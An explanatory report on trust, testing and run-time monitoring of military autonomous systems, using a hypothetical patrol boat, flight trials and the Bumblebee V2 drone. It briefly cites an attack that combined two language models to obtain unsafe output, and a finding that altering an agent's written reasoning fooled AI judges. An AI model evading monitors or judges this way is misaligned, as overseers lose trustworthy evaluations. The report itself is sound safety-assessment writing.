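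Explaining the advice might encourage people to check it. In the experiment with 131 students, each student completed half the missions with a basic display and half with a fuller one that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. The fuller display contained the information needed to catch the aid's errors. The results below are for the students who saw no confidence labels.

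| Measure | Basic display | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The explanation raised overall accuracy from about 82 to 87 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from students accepting right advice more often. Their trust rose, while their ability to catch wrong advice hardly changed. If students accepted right advice and caught wrong advice at the same rates with a less reliable aid, the explanation would help less. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller explanation made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from right advice.

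Letting people choose when to see an explanation did not make them more accurate than a fixed display did. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. Students asked for the fuller explanation on 41 per cent of missions, and about a fifth never asked for it. In the experiment that measured perceived difficulty, they asked more often when a mission looked hard, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. An officer who can ask for an explanation still has to suspect that she needs one, and she has little reason to suspect it when a wrong answer looks plausible.

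In these two experiments, even the fixed explanation did not significantly improve the students' ability to tell right advice from wrong. But when the team pooled its results on this task, fuller explanation improved accuracy and raised trust. The pooled result deserves more weight than either experiment, but it comes from students. Lee and See report a study in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. Military crews might therefore be more likely to accept wrong advice, unless their expertise also helps them spot it.

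### What pilots of uncrewed aircraft report

*Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Southampton and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, draws on interviews with nine pilots. Five served in the Royal Air Force and four flew for companies. They averaged 527 hours on medium or large uncrewed aircraft. Each described one occasion when they had stepped in during automated flight and one when the system had prompted them to.

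Operators sometimes notice a failure before the system reports it, as pilots did in three of the nine cases in which they stepped in on their own initiative. But the interviews are weak evidence of how often operators miss a failure, because the researchers asked only about events that had not ended badly, and a pilot can't describe a problem that nobody noticed.

The pilots' trust depended heavily on knowing what the aircraft was doing. Remarks that the researchers linked to low trust were most often about not understanding the automation well enough (17 remarks) or not knowing the aircraft's status or mode (16). One pilot would not have trusted the aircraft during an incident "because I don't know what it's doing". Remarks linked to high trust were most often about having seen the system work before, including after a failure (14). The counts don't measure how much each subject affected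 anyone's decisions.

It makes sense to distrust a machine whose state is unclear, but a spoofed position can produce the kind of normal-looking display that reassured these pilots.

Their accounts also show that operators can keep relying on automation they doubt. One pilot, who doubted the aircraft's sensor data, left the automation on but added airspeed as a margin. Others kept relying on the automation during a fault because they had no means of flying the aircraft by hand. A log of when operators took control would have missed the doubt in both cases.

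In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) also studied real flights, using an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that models of trust should describe how it changes over time, not treat it as fixed. Because they examined normal flights, their study can show how trust develops when all goes well, but not whether people notice when something goes wrong.

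### Why taking over is difficult

An operator who has been watching a patrol boat's camera feed must work out its speed, which vessels are nearby and how it responds to the wheel before she can steer safely, whereas someone who had been steering for ten minutes would already know. She also has to find out what manoeuvre the software was carrying out, or her first command may conflict with it. The boat keeps moving while she does this, covering about 200 metres in 20 seconds at 20 knots. If she is responsible for several boats, she may need longer just to recall what this one was doing.

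Handovers also tend to come when steering is most difficult. If the software steers only in easy conditions, the officer gets little practice before having to take over in hard ones. Researchers describe a person in this position as "out of the loop".

Distance makes it harder for operators to notice when something is wrong. Grindley and colleagues note that the pilot of an uncrewed aircraft cannot feel it move and usually cannot hear it, so the screen may be the only source of information. Safety pilots standing near the aircraft could sometimes hear a change in the engine and use it to decide what to do. Many displays show only current values and give a warning once a value crosses a limit. A pilot who has not been watching cannot tell whether oil pressure, for example, has been falling for an hour or ten seconds. The researchers recommend displays that show trends and suggest testing whether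 engine sound would help.

Telling operators to watch more closely would not help much. The pilots said constant monitoring was tiring and that their attention could drop until some event revived it.

### Training

Grindley and colleagues recommend that crews practise with partial and gradual failures of sensors, communications and flight controls, as well as the standard emergencies. A crew that has rehearsed only a complete sensor failure may not notice when a sensor's readings slowly drift. Some of the pilots already discussed possible emergencies many times a year, and one said that working out afterwards what had happened and why had repaired trust in the system. This is a better basis for restoring trust than an apology, because the pilot learns something about when the system fails.

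These are the opinions of experienced people, not tests of whether such training works. The same is true of the Defense Science Board's proposal that people and machines rehearse missions together. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines, and called for more experiments in operational conditions.

In the first of the 2025 student experiments, students learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right. They accepted right advice more often later in the experiment than earlier, but they became no better at rejecting wrong advice. A few hours in a laboratory can't show what months of training would do, but a crew that trains mainly with software that is working well may also learn to accept right advice without learning to reject wrong advice. Exercises should therefore include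 plausible wrong answers, and instructors should show the crew afterwards which ones it accepted.

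## What can testing before deployment establish?

Instructors can show a crew plausible wrong answers only if someone already knows where the software goes wrong. That knowledge comes mainly from trials before deployment. Trials are good at revealing faults, but they are much weaker as proof that few faults remain, because a long run of successes rules out less than most people expect.

### What a run of successes proves

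Suppose the patrol boat fails on a share p of its passages, and that each passage is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n passages without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were 10 per cent, the boat would complete 30 passages in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so a tester who sees it do so has good reason to think that p is lower. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is the p that solves

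(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that the boat fails on fewer than 1 per cent of passages takes 299 trials without a failure, because a boat with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would produce that record at most one time in twenty. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent by the same standard takes 2,995 trials without a failure. In either case, the true rate may be far below the bound.

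Good systems can fail this test too. A boat that fails on average once in 200 passages has half the failure rate that the 1 per cent standard allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 passages in a row without failure. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but they then need 473 passages. If engineers instead fix the fault and continue testing, they have changed the software, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

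### Why conditions multiply the trials

A record of 299 passages without a failure applies to the mix of conditions in those trials. If one passage in ten was in a harbour, the boat has made only about 30 harbour passages, and its failure rate there, which is the figure an officer about to enter a harbour needs, could still be as high as 9.5 per cent.

Suppose the testers want the 1 per cent standard to hold in every combination of six conditions, each with two settings: day or night, calm or rough water, clear air or fog, few vessels or many, satellite positioning available or jammed, and radio link working or lost. There are 2^6 = 64 combinations, which need 64 × 299 = 19,136 trials. At ten passages a day, that would take more than five years. The 0.1 per cent standard would take 191,680 trials, and each further two-way condition would double the number. Even then, if the boat failed on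 exactly 1 per cent of passages in every combination, about three of the 64 would probably still pass by luck.

Testers can run fewer trials by choosing combinations of conditions carefully. Six combinations can cover every pair of settings at least once, such as fog with a lost link, and need only 1,794 trials. But this works only if each failure is caused by one or two conditions. A fault that appears only when fog, many vessels and a lost radio link occur together could go undetected. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that nobody has validated this assumption for agentic systems, which pursue a goal by choosing their own steps, tools and sources of information.

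### How operation breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions occur as often as they will in use, that the software does not change and that the adversary does not adapt. None of these assumptions is safe in military use.

Trials on the same day share the weather, the chart and often the crew. Suppose the boat makes 300 passages, 30 a day for ten days, and all the passages on any one day succeed or fail together. The testers then have ten independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Real trials usually fall somewhere between these two cases, but the number of passages alone doesn't show where.

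The mix of conditions also changes between testing and operation. Safety rules may keep a test boat away from ferries and out of storms, while a commander may send the boat out because the weather is too dangerous for a crew. Testers can correct for a different mix if they have enough results from each condition, but not for conditions they never tested.

Software changes through updates and sometimes through its own learning. Even if a new version is better, trials of the old one count as evidence for it only if engineers can argue that the change could not affect the behaviour tested. They could probably argue this after correcting a spelling mistake on a menu, but they could not after retraining the recogniser.

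The calculation is least reliable when an adversary is involved. Suppose the boat fails in one set of circumstances out of 10,000. Testers who choose circumstances at random would have only a 3 per cent chance of encountering that set in 299 passages, and they could truthfully report a very low failure rate, but an enemy who discovers those circumstances can create them every time.

### Simulation with live checks

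Nobody can run 19,136 passages at sea for every version of a boat, but a computer can simulate them in days. The Defense Science Board (2016) based its proposed method on this difference. It accepted that conventional testing could not cover every input to an autonomous system, particularly one that must act for a time without contact.

Testers first build a model of the system and its surroundings, then simulate thousands of random but realistic cases and compare the results statistically with the required standard. Finally, they test the real system in "corner cases", where several conditions are at their extremes, to check whether it behaves as the model predicted. For the patrol boat, a corner case might be a night passage in fog and rough water with the radio link lost. There are too few live tests to establish a failure rate by themselves, so testers estimate it from the simulation.

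The board wanted this to start early, so that developers could model, build, test and modify in quick cycles. It said the approach had worked for commercial systems and cited Israel Aerospace Industries, which used the robot simulator Gazebo this way. It gave no figures for how closely simulated results matched real ones, so its account shows that the method is practical but not how accurate it is.

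### When the simulation is wrong

More simulated runs reduce chance error, but they don't correct a mistake in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out floating kelp, but the real boat meets it on 5 per cent of passages and fails on a fifth of those because of it. Kelp alone then makes the boat fail on 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 per cent of passages. After 19,136 clean simulated passages, the calculated upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.016 per cent, more than 60 times too low. Another million clean runs would lower the bound further without changing the boat's actual failure rate.

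Live checks can expose the mistake if the testers think to include kelp, but a handful may not be enough. If the boat fails on a fifth of passages through kelp, it has a 33 per cent chance of completing five live passages without a failure. The testers would need 14 passages to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5 per cent.

Good test results at the extremes may not carry over to the conditions in between. For example, an uncrewed boat might steer well by camera in clear air and by radar in thick fog, but in moderate mist it might switch back and forth between the two and lose track of a nearby vessel.

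When a live test contradicts the simulation, every simulated result that relied on the faulty part of the model is in doubt. The testers need to correct the model and run those cases again, rather than only fix the boat's behaviour in the one case they tested live.

Models can also become outdated. The Defense Science Board found that some US programmes built models to compare early designs, then failed to update them as the design changed. Such a model may accurately describe an early design but not the finished boat. The board also wanted the Pentagon to hold the full sources of the models and data. This is sensible because a buyer needs to inspect a model to check what it leaves out. Test data also need protection, because a record of the conditions in which the boat fails would help an enemy.

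### Why learning systems outgrow their tests

Software that keeps learning makes the problem worse because its behaviour depends on what it has already encountered and in what order. If the patrol boat can have four kinds of encounter, there are more than a million (4^10) possible sequences of ten encounters. Most of these sequences may lead to much the same behaviour, but testers cannot tell beforehand which ones will not.

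There may also be no fixed right answer to test against. The Defense Science Board pointed out that learning software may find useful patterns nobody expected, so a different answer from last month's may be an improvement. It concluded that the Pentagon's testing methods were inadequate for such software and recommended testing throughout the software's life. Developers would release small changes often, test each one, and return to the previous version if users found the new behaviour unacceptable. The board thought the Pentagon's strict separation between tests during development and tests by troops hindered this approach.

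It proposed trying this first on software that plans supply deliveries, because experts can quickly judge whether a plan is good. That is a sound place to start, but success there would be little evidence that the approach works for weapons. If the patrol boat follows the wrong vessel, the officer may not find out for weeks, or ever, so testers would have far less to learn from.

The board also suggested that research begin with how armed forces qualify people, who are still trusted even though they keep learning. The comparison has limits. An examiner can reasonably expect a navigator who copes with one crowded harbour to cope with a similar one. But software that recognises vehicles can lose much of its accuracy when someone throws a net over a vehicle, so one success is weaker evidence that it will succeed again.

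Engineers can keep test results valid for longer by switching off the boat's learning before testing begins, but the boat then can't adapt when an enemy changes tactics. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for some functions, such as keeping the boat away from swimmers, but may not be for others, such as recognising a new kind of decoy.

### What adversarial testing adds

In adversarial testing, a "red team" plays the enemy and looks for ways to make the system fail. The Defense Science Board wanted tests to include jamming, cyberattacks and other measures an adversary could be expected to use. It also wanted testers to check whether an enemy could provoke harmful behaviour in groups of machines that respond to one another.

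A red team searches for failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. If the team knew that an uncrewed boat turned for home after losing its communications link, it might try to jam the link early in testing.

Red-team results can't be interpreted in the same way as results from random trials. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often the boat would fail on an ordinary patrol. If the red team finds no weakness, the testers have learned only that this team couldn't find one with the tools and time it had. They can't put that result into the 3/n formula, because the attacks weren't chosen at random. A navy therefore needs both random trials and red-team tests.

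Red teams should also attack the whole system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker tried to obtain unsafe output from two AI models. The models complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately, but the attacker succeeded 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The figures don't carry over to boats or weapons, because these were language models and the attacker arranged the combination. But the experiment shows that safe results for each part can be poor evidence that the whole system is safe.

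### Eight assumptions that established tests make

To find the assumptions behind existing test methods, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that agentic systems weaken eight assumptions. Their paper is about software that helps commanders plan and coordinate, which the US Department of War began introducing under the name Agent Network in June 2026. An uncrewed vehicle that chooses its own course of action, remembers earlier missions and works with other machines would raise many of the same problems. The examples below are based on the paper's imaginary scenarios.

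| What the tests assume | How an agentic system can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two transfers of units look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected just before it advances |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The system chooses which sensors and reports to consult |
| Connections to other systems are fixed | An ally's system joins after the tests |
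| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Small early differences grow, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The system carries its own inferences from one watch to the next, with no new software version |
| The objective stays the same | New priorities may reflect fresh intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intent, and look identical |
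| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Supply, strike and reconnaissance plans are each sound but assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations come so fast that approval becomes routine |

Several of these are broader versions of the assumptions behind the 3/n rule. If a system stores information from earlier trials, the trials are not independent. If it picks its own sources, the testers no longer control the conditions they are trying to sample.

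According to the paper, test results, even if accurate, don't justify claims about the system in service. A programme can therefore complete every required test and still provide little reason to believe that the system will behave the same way in the field.

It is reasonable not to demand identical results from software, since armed forces already rely on human staffs that produce different plans for the same problem. But commanders have long experience of how staffs differ and go wrong, and little experience with these systems. Variation also makes it harder to compare designs in tests. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents were smaller than the variation between runs of the same system, so a tester who ran each design once could easily pick the wrong one.

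The paper argues that testers should replace broad claims, such as "the system is reliable", with narrower ones that evidence can support. They might show that a system works in one stated role, that it blocks certain dangerous actions, or that its results vary by no more than a stated amount. They would also judge the steps the system took, since it can reach a good outcome in a dangerous way.

The findings come from reading descriptions of test methods and reasoning about where those methods would fail. The team did not test any agentic system, and it notes that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Many of the remedies it discusses are recent proposals that nobody has tried in a military setting. The list is therefore best used to decide what to ask about a test programme, since it cannot prove that a particular programme has failed.

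### A proposal for measuring readiness

Armed forces often describe how mature a technology is on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operation. Even an AI system that ranks high on this scale may fail on unfamiliar inputs, so Browne and Bailey proposed five additional criteria in 2025:

- alignment, or whether the system's behaviour fits the commander's goals and the rules of engagement
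- justified confidence, or whether test evidence supports relying on it
- governance, or whether someone is responsible for overseeing it and managing changes
- data readiness, or whether its training and test data represent the conditions of use
- human readiness, or whether its users have the training and procedures they need

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each measure, so a high score on one could not make up for a low score on another. For instance, a recogniser trained mostly on daytime pictures would have low data readiness for night operations, even if it was accurate by day. Commanders could still use a system with a known weakness, but would have to record the weakness and plan for it.

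This is better than a single number, and it would probably expose gaps that a successful demonstration hides. But the proposal includes no test results and doesn't set the minimum standards, and setting them is the hardest part. Browne and Bailey say that a safety-critical function may need thousands of simulated sorties. The arithmetic above is consistent with that, and suggests that even thousands may cover only a few combinations of conditions.

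### A test programme in 2026

The Bumblebee V2, a small American drone that destroys other drones by flying into them, was tested while its software was still changing. A Pentagon task force, JIATF 401, bought prototypes to protect military bases. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, Paratroopers Test New Counter-UAS* (2026) describes the first operational test, on 22 April, with 20 paratroopers. It quotes Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, the task force's senior enlisted adviser, as saying that the recognition software lets the drone lock on and attack autonomously.

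By July, the Bumblebee V2 drone still did not hit its target on every attempt. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) describes a later assessment at Fort Benning, Georgia, where its reporter saw one drone lock on to a target and then lose it. In a handful of cases, a drone missed before hitting its target. An operator said the software was worse at picking out targets against trees than against blue sky. Rowley saw "marked improvement" but said the technology was "definitely not there yet". Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) reports that operators and officials also said the technology needed further development before production.

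None of these accounts gives a hit rate. A single rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because it would depend on how many targets flew in front of trees. AFCEA's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* (2026) reports that the manufacturer brought 25 drones to the April tests. Even if every one had intercepted its target, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 11 per cent.

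The software also improved during the programme. *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026) reports nine weeks of evaluation during the year, the last three of which were the first formal assessment. An officer told Janes that recognition had improved significantly between week one and week nine, partly because of soldiers' feedback. This is the quick cycle of testing and changing that the Defense Science Board wanted, and it seems to have made a better drone. But the results from the early weeks describe software that has since changed. To establish a failure rate, the task force would have to leave the software unchanged for long enough to count failures.

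The July assessment used experienced pilots so that differences in skill would not obscure how well the software worked. But Rowley thinks the drone's main advantage is that it doesn't need an experienced pilot, and he wants novices to fly it in the next assessment. Until they do, the tests provide little evidence of how well the drone works for its intended users. If the programme moves on, Roaten reports, the task force will test the drone in several places and with different services, which should also show how much its performance depends on the background.

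### What has changed since 2016

Practice has moved towards the Defense Science Board's advice in some respects. Soldiers flew the Bumblebee while its developers were still changing it, and Browne and Bailey report that the Pentagon is investing in shared facilities for testing AI. Researchers have also developed methods for scoring each step a system takes as well as the result.

Scoring thousands of simulated missions by hand would be slow, so some of these methods use another AI model as the judge. Richard and colleagues report that no judge performed well on every type of task in the first comparison of such judges with expert ratings. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Testers would therefore need to check the judge against human ratings before relying on its scores.

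There has been less progress on testing software that changes in service. In 2016 the board called for research into how to do this. Ten years later, Richard and colleagues found that repeat testing still depends on someone declaring a new software release. They found no method, in the practices they reviewed, for re-establishing how a system behaves after it has changed without a new release. If a patrol boat's software changed the distance it classes as "normal" over forty encounters, its version number would stay the same, so those procedures would not trigger a retest.

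## Can a system detect that it is outside its limits?

Since a boat's behaviour can change in service without triggering a retest, some checking has to happen on board while the boat is under way. Engineers know how to do this for limits they can express as numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle. Building software that detects when other software has misread a picture is much harder.

### Run-time assurance

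Run-time assurance means monitoring a system as it operates and switching to a safer behaviour as it nears a limit. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, traces to a 2001 publication by Sha. On the patrol boat, a complex controller would steer, perhaps with learned software that nobody can check completely. A much simpler backup controller would do only one thing, such as stop the boat, and engineers could test it thoroughly. A monitor would track the boat's position and speed, and a switching rule would determine which controller's command reaches the engine and rudder.

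The Simplex monitor doesn't need to diagnose what has gone wrong. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies the design to uncrewed aircraft, where the switch works the same way after a fault as after a cyberattack. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA (2024) describe Simplex as an emerging way to bring AI and other unverified software into safety-critical use.

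Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers need not repeat the safety proof each time they change the complex controller. That would help with software that changes every few weeks, though the paper adds that the method still requires some confidence in the controller itself.

The switch has to happen while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it is already unsafe because no braking can stop it in time. The safe set, S, contains only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. If x is the vehicle's current state, u is the complex controller's command and F is a model that predicts the next state, the rule is

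use u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise use the backup's command

If the model is right, a vehicle that starts in S stays in S. The rule accepts the complex controller's command only if it leads to another state in S, and the backup controller's command always leads to one.

Suppose the boat is heading for a moored barge at 10 metres per second, about 20 knots, and its backup can slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

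v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 0.5) = 100 metres

The monitor checks the distance once a second. At 115 metres, the boat continues because another second at full speed would still leave 105. At 105 metres, the backup takes over because another second would leave 95, which is below the 100-metre minimum.

For a complicated vehicle, S may be impossible to work out in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted next state and check that the vehicle would end up somewhere safe, such as at rest in open water. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the vehicle can follow the last plan that passed the check.

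Designers must also choose when to return control. If the complex controller regains control as soon as the boat re-enters S, it may steer straight for the barge again, and the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. Keeping the backup in control until the boat is well clear avoids this but interrupts the mission for longer.

### When the model is wrong

If a current pushing the boat towards the barge reduces its braking to 0.4 metres per second every second, the boat needs 125 metres to stop. A monitor still set to 0.5 will again start the backup at 105 metres, and the boat will hit the barge at 4 metres per second. If poor visibility prevents the radar from detecting the barge until it is 60 metres away, a boat travelling at 10 metres per second cannot stop in time under any switching rule. The monitor would have had to keep the boat's speed below about 7.7 metres per second.

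A wider margin protects against such errors but leaves the complex controller less room to work. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to recover some of that room by switching among several backups as circumstances change. Another remedy is to estimate the disturbance. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes software that estimates the forces disturbing a boat and uses the estimate to predict which states the boat could reach. The researchers tested it on a Clearpath Heron, a small uncrewed boat.

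### Flight trials

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as run-time assurance, with the pilot as the unverified controller.

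Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing autonomy software. Their system blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how far inside the safe set the aircraft is, and β sets how abruptly the backup takes over. λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set, where the pilot has almost full control, and rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control.

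In September 2024 the system completed 14 tests in five flights while a pilot tried to break its limits. It kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and inside a virtual fence in others. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model represented. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

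These flights show that the method can run in real time on a fast jet. They are weaker evidence about autonomy in war, because the system supervised a human pilot and nobody was jamming or deceiving its sensors. The proof of safety applies to a simplified model that ignores wind. Fourteen successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. Singletary also has a commercial interest, as chief executive of a company that develops such systems.

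NASA has flown small uncrewed aircraft with a monitor that runs independently of the autopilot, according to Ancel (2024). When the monitor detects a hazard, the aircraft can carry out a contingency manoeuvre automatically or a pilot can intervene.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The barge calculation needs only a distance, a speed and a braking rate. To detect that conditions differ from those in the training data, software needs a measure of unfamiliarity. One option is to calculate how far an input lies from the training data. Suppose waves on the boat's training voyages averaged 0.8 metres, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.3, and the boat had on average six vessels nearby, with a standard deviation of three. Today the waves are 1.4 metres high and there are 12 vessels. Each figure is two standard deviations above its average, which is not remarkable alone. If waves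 and traffic vary independently, the combined distance is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

With an alarm threshold of 2.5, the boat would report the combination as unfamiliar.

Software can measure how far a new picture is from those the recogniser was trained on by comparing hundreds of numbers that the recogniser calculates from each picture. But if the recogniser mistakes a floating crane for a warship, the crane's numbers may be close to a warship's, so the distance may look normal. Developers can also train several recognisers and treat differences between their labels as a warning, though recognisers trained on the same pictures may all give the same wrong label. *GURU* cites research by Ovadia and colleagues which found that software's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when new data differ from the training data.

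A check against physics may catch errors that these methods miss. The boat can predict its position from its speed and heading, then compare the result with the satellite reading. A jump of 50 metres in one second must be false. But if an enemy shifts the reported position by only half a metre per second, the discrepancy looks like drift from a one-knot current.

Some monitors are designed to warn operators before a problem occurs. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a method that uses a learned model of a vessel to predict its future state and whether that state will be abnormal, so that a shipmaster can act beforehand. The method outperformed two others in most scenarios, but its results varied between vessels and with noise, and it had not yet been tested on operational data from industrial vessels.

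*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) addresses a narrower task, checking whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. In one simulation, an underwater vehicle followed a pipeline, and its safety proof covered only certain positions and headings. The monitor tracked many possible values of both to estimate whether the vehicle was still within the range the proof covered. Such an alarm would be more useful to the officer than a general warning because she would learn which evidence no longer applied.

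### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of turning past errors into a margin with a known success rate. Suppose the boat predicts where another vessel will be in one minute. Engineers test it on 99 past encounters that were not in its training data and rank the errors from smallest to largest. They will accept an error rate, α, of 10 per cent, so they take the 90th error, say 12 metres, and the boat draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position. With n past encounters, they take the error with rank

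(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and the guarantee is

P(true position is inside the circle) ≥ 1 − α

This holds because the new encounter's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks if the encounter comes from the same source as the old ones. The encounter lies outside the circle only if its error ranks 91st or higher, which happens ten times in 100. The argument doesn't depend on how the software makes its predictions, so it works for a neural network too.

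The 90 per cent coverage depends on the new encounter resembling the old ones. Suppose about 60 per cent of the old errors were below 6 metres, and rough water doubles every error. Only errors that would have been below 6 metres in the old conditions now fall within the 12-metre circle, so coverage drops to about 60 per cent, although the officer still sees the circle labelled "90 per cent".

The guarantee is also an average. If nine encounters in ten are in open water, the boat could be right 97 per cent of the time there and only 27 per cent of the time in harbour, because

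0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90

Engineers can calculate a separate margin for harbours, but they need enough harbour encounters to do so.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the method to calibrate safety alerts for test pilots flying aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. The calibration data come from simulated flights, so the promised error rate is only as reliable as the simulation.

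### What an alarm means, and what silence means

Suppose a monitor detects 80 per cent of the moments when the boat is outside its operating envelope and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the rest. These invented figures give the following results for 1,000 moments.

| | 100 moments outside | 500 moments outside |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 80 | 400 |
| Missed | 20 | 100 |
| False alarms | 45 | 25 |
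| Alarms that are right | 64% | 94% |
| Silent moments that are outside | 2.3% | 17% |

Worsening conditions make the monitor's alarms more believable but its silence less so. On the better day, the boat is outside its envelope in about one in 44 of the moments when the monitor is silent. On the worse day, the figure is about one in six, and an officer who learned to rely on silence earlier may not realise this. If the new conditions also differ from those the monitor's designers prepared for, it may catch fewer than 80 per cent of the moments when the boat is outside its envelope. If it caught only 40 per cent on the worse day, the boat would be outside in 39 per cent of silent moments.

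Repeated checks may not soon correct a miss, because a crane that looks like a warship now will probably still look like one a second later. If each check were independent, the chance of missing three in a row would be only 0.8 per cent.

Designers can make the monitor more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. If each moment lasts a minute, 45 false alarms in 1,000 moments already means about one every 22 minutes. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The system's designers therefore ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. That order makes sense because the system can't protect pilots who have turned it off.

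### Choosing a fallback

Detecting a problem helps only if the system has something better to do next. Each of the usual fallbacks can be the wrong choice.

| Fallback | When it may help | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The boat is in quiet, friendly water | It is in a shipping lane or within an enemy's reach |
| Return | The route is clear and the boat's position is reliable | An enemy has caused the alarm to send it home, or could follow it there |
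| Loiter | A lost radio link is likely to come back soon | Fuel is low, or the enemy can fire at the waiting area |
| Continue with fewer functions | The remaining functions don't need the failed one | The boat would keep navigating by a false position |
| Ask a person | The link works and there is time to think | The link is jammed, or a collision is seconds away |

The right choice also depends on the vehicle. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers may have it loiter in a safe circle.

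An enemy can exploit a return-to-base mode by jamming the radio link or, as the Defense Science Board warned in 2016, through a cyberattack. Designers could make the response harder to predict, but that would also make it harder for the officer to predict. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked Auto GCAS partly because its manoeuvre matched their own training. It may be better to let the officer choose the fallback before each mission, so that she knows what to expect without the enemy knowing too.

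A fallback also needs its own limits. For example, Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling. Two fallbacks may conflict as well. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a virtual fence. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by crossing the fence, which might matter a great deal if the fence follows a national border. A system that considers both limits could find a manoeuvre that respects both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

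Stopping is often a poor default in war because it ends the mission and may leave the patrol boat exposed. Sofia and colleagues argue that run-time monitoring should allow "graceful degradation", in which a system loses some abilities but keeps working. For example, if its camera failed, the boat might slow down and stop identifying vessels but continue to track them by radar.

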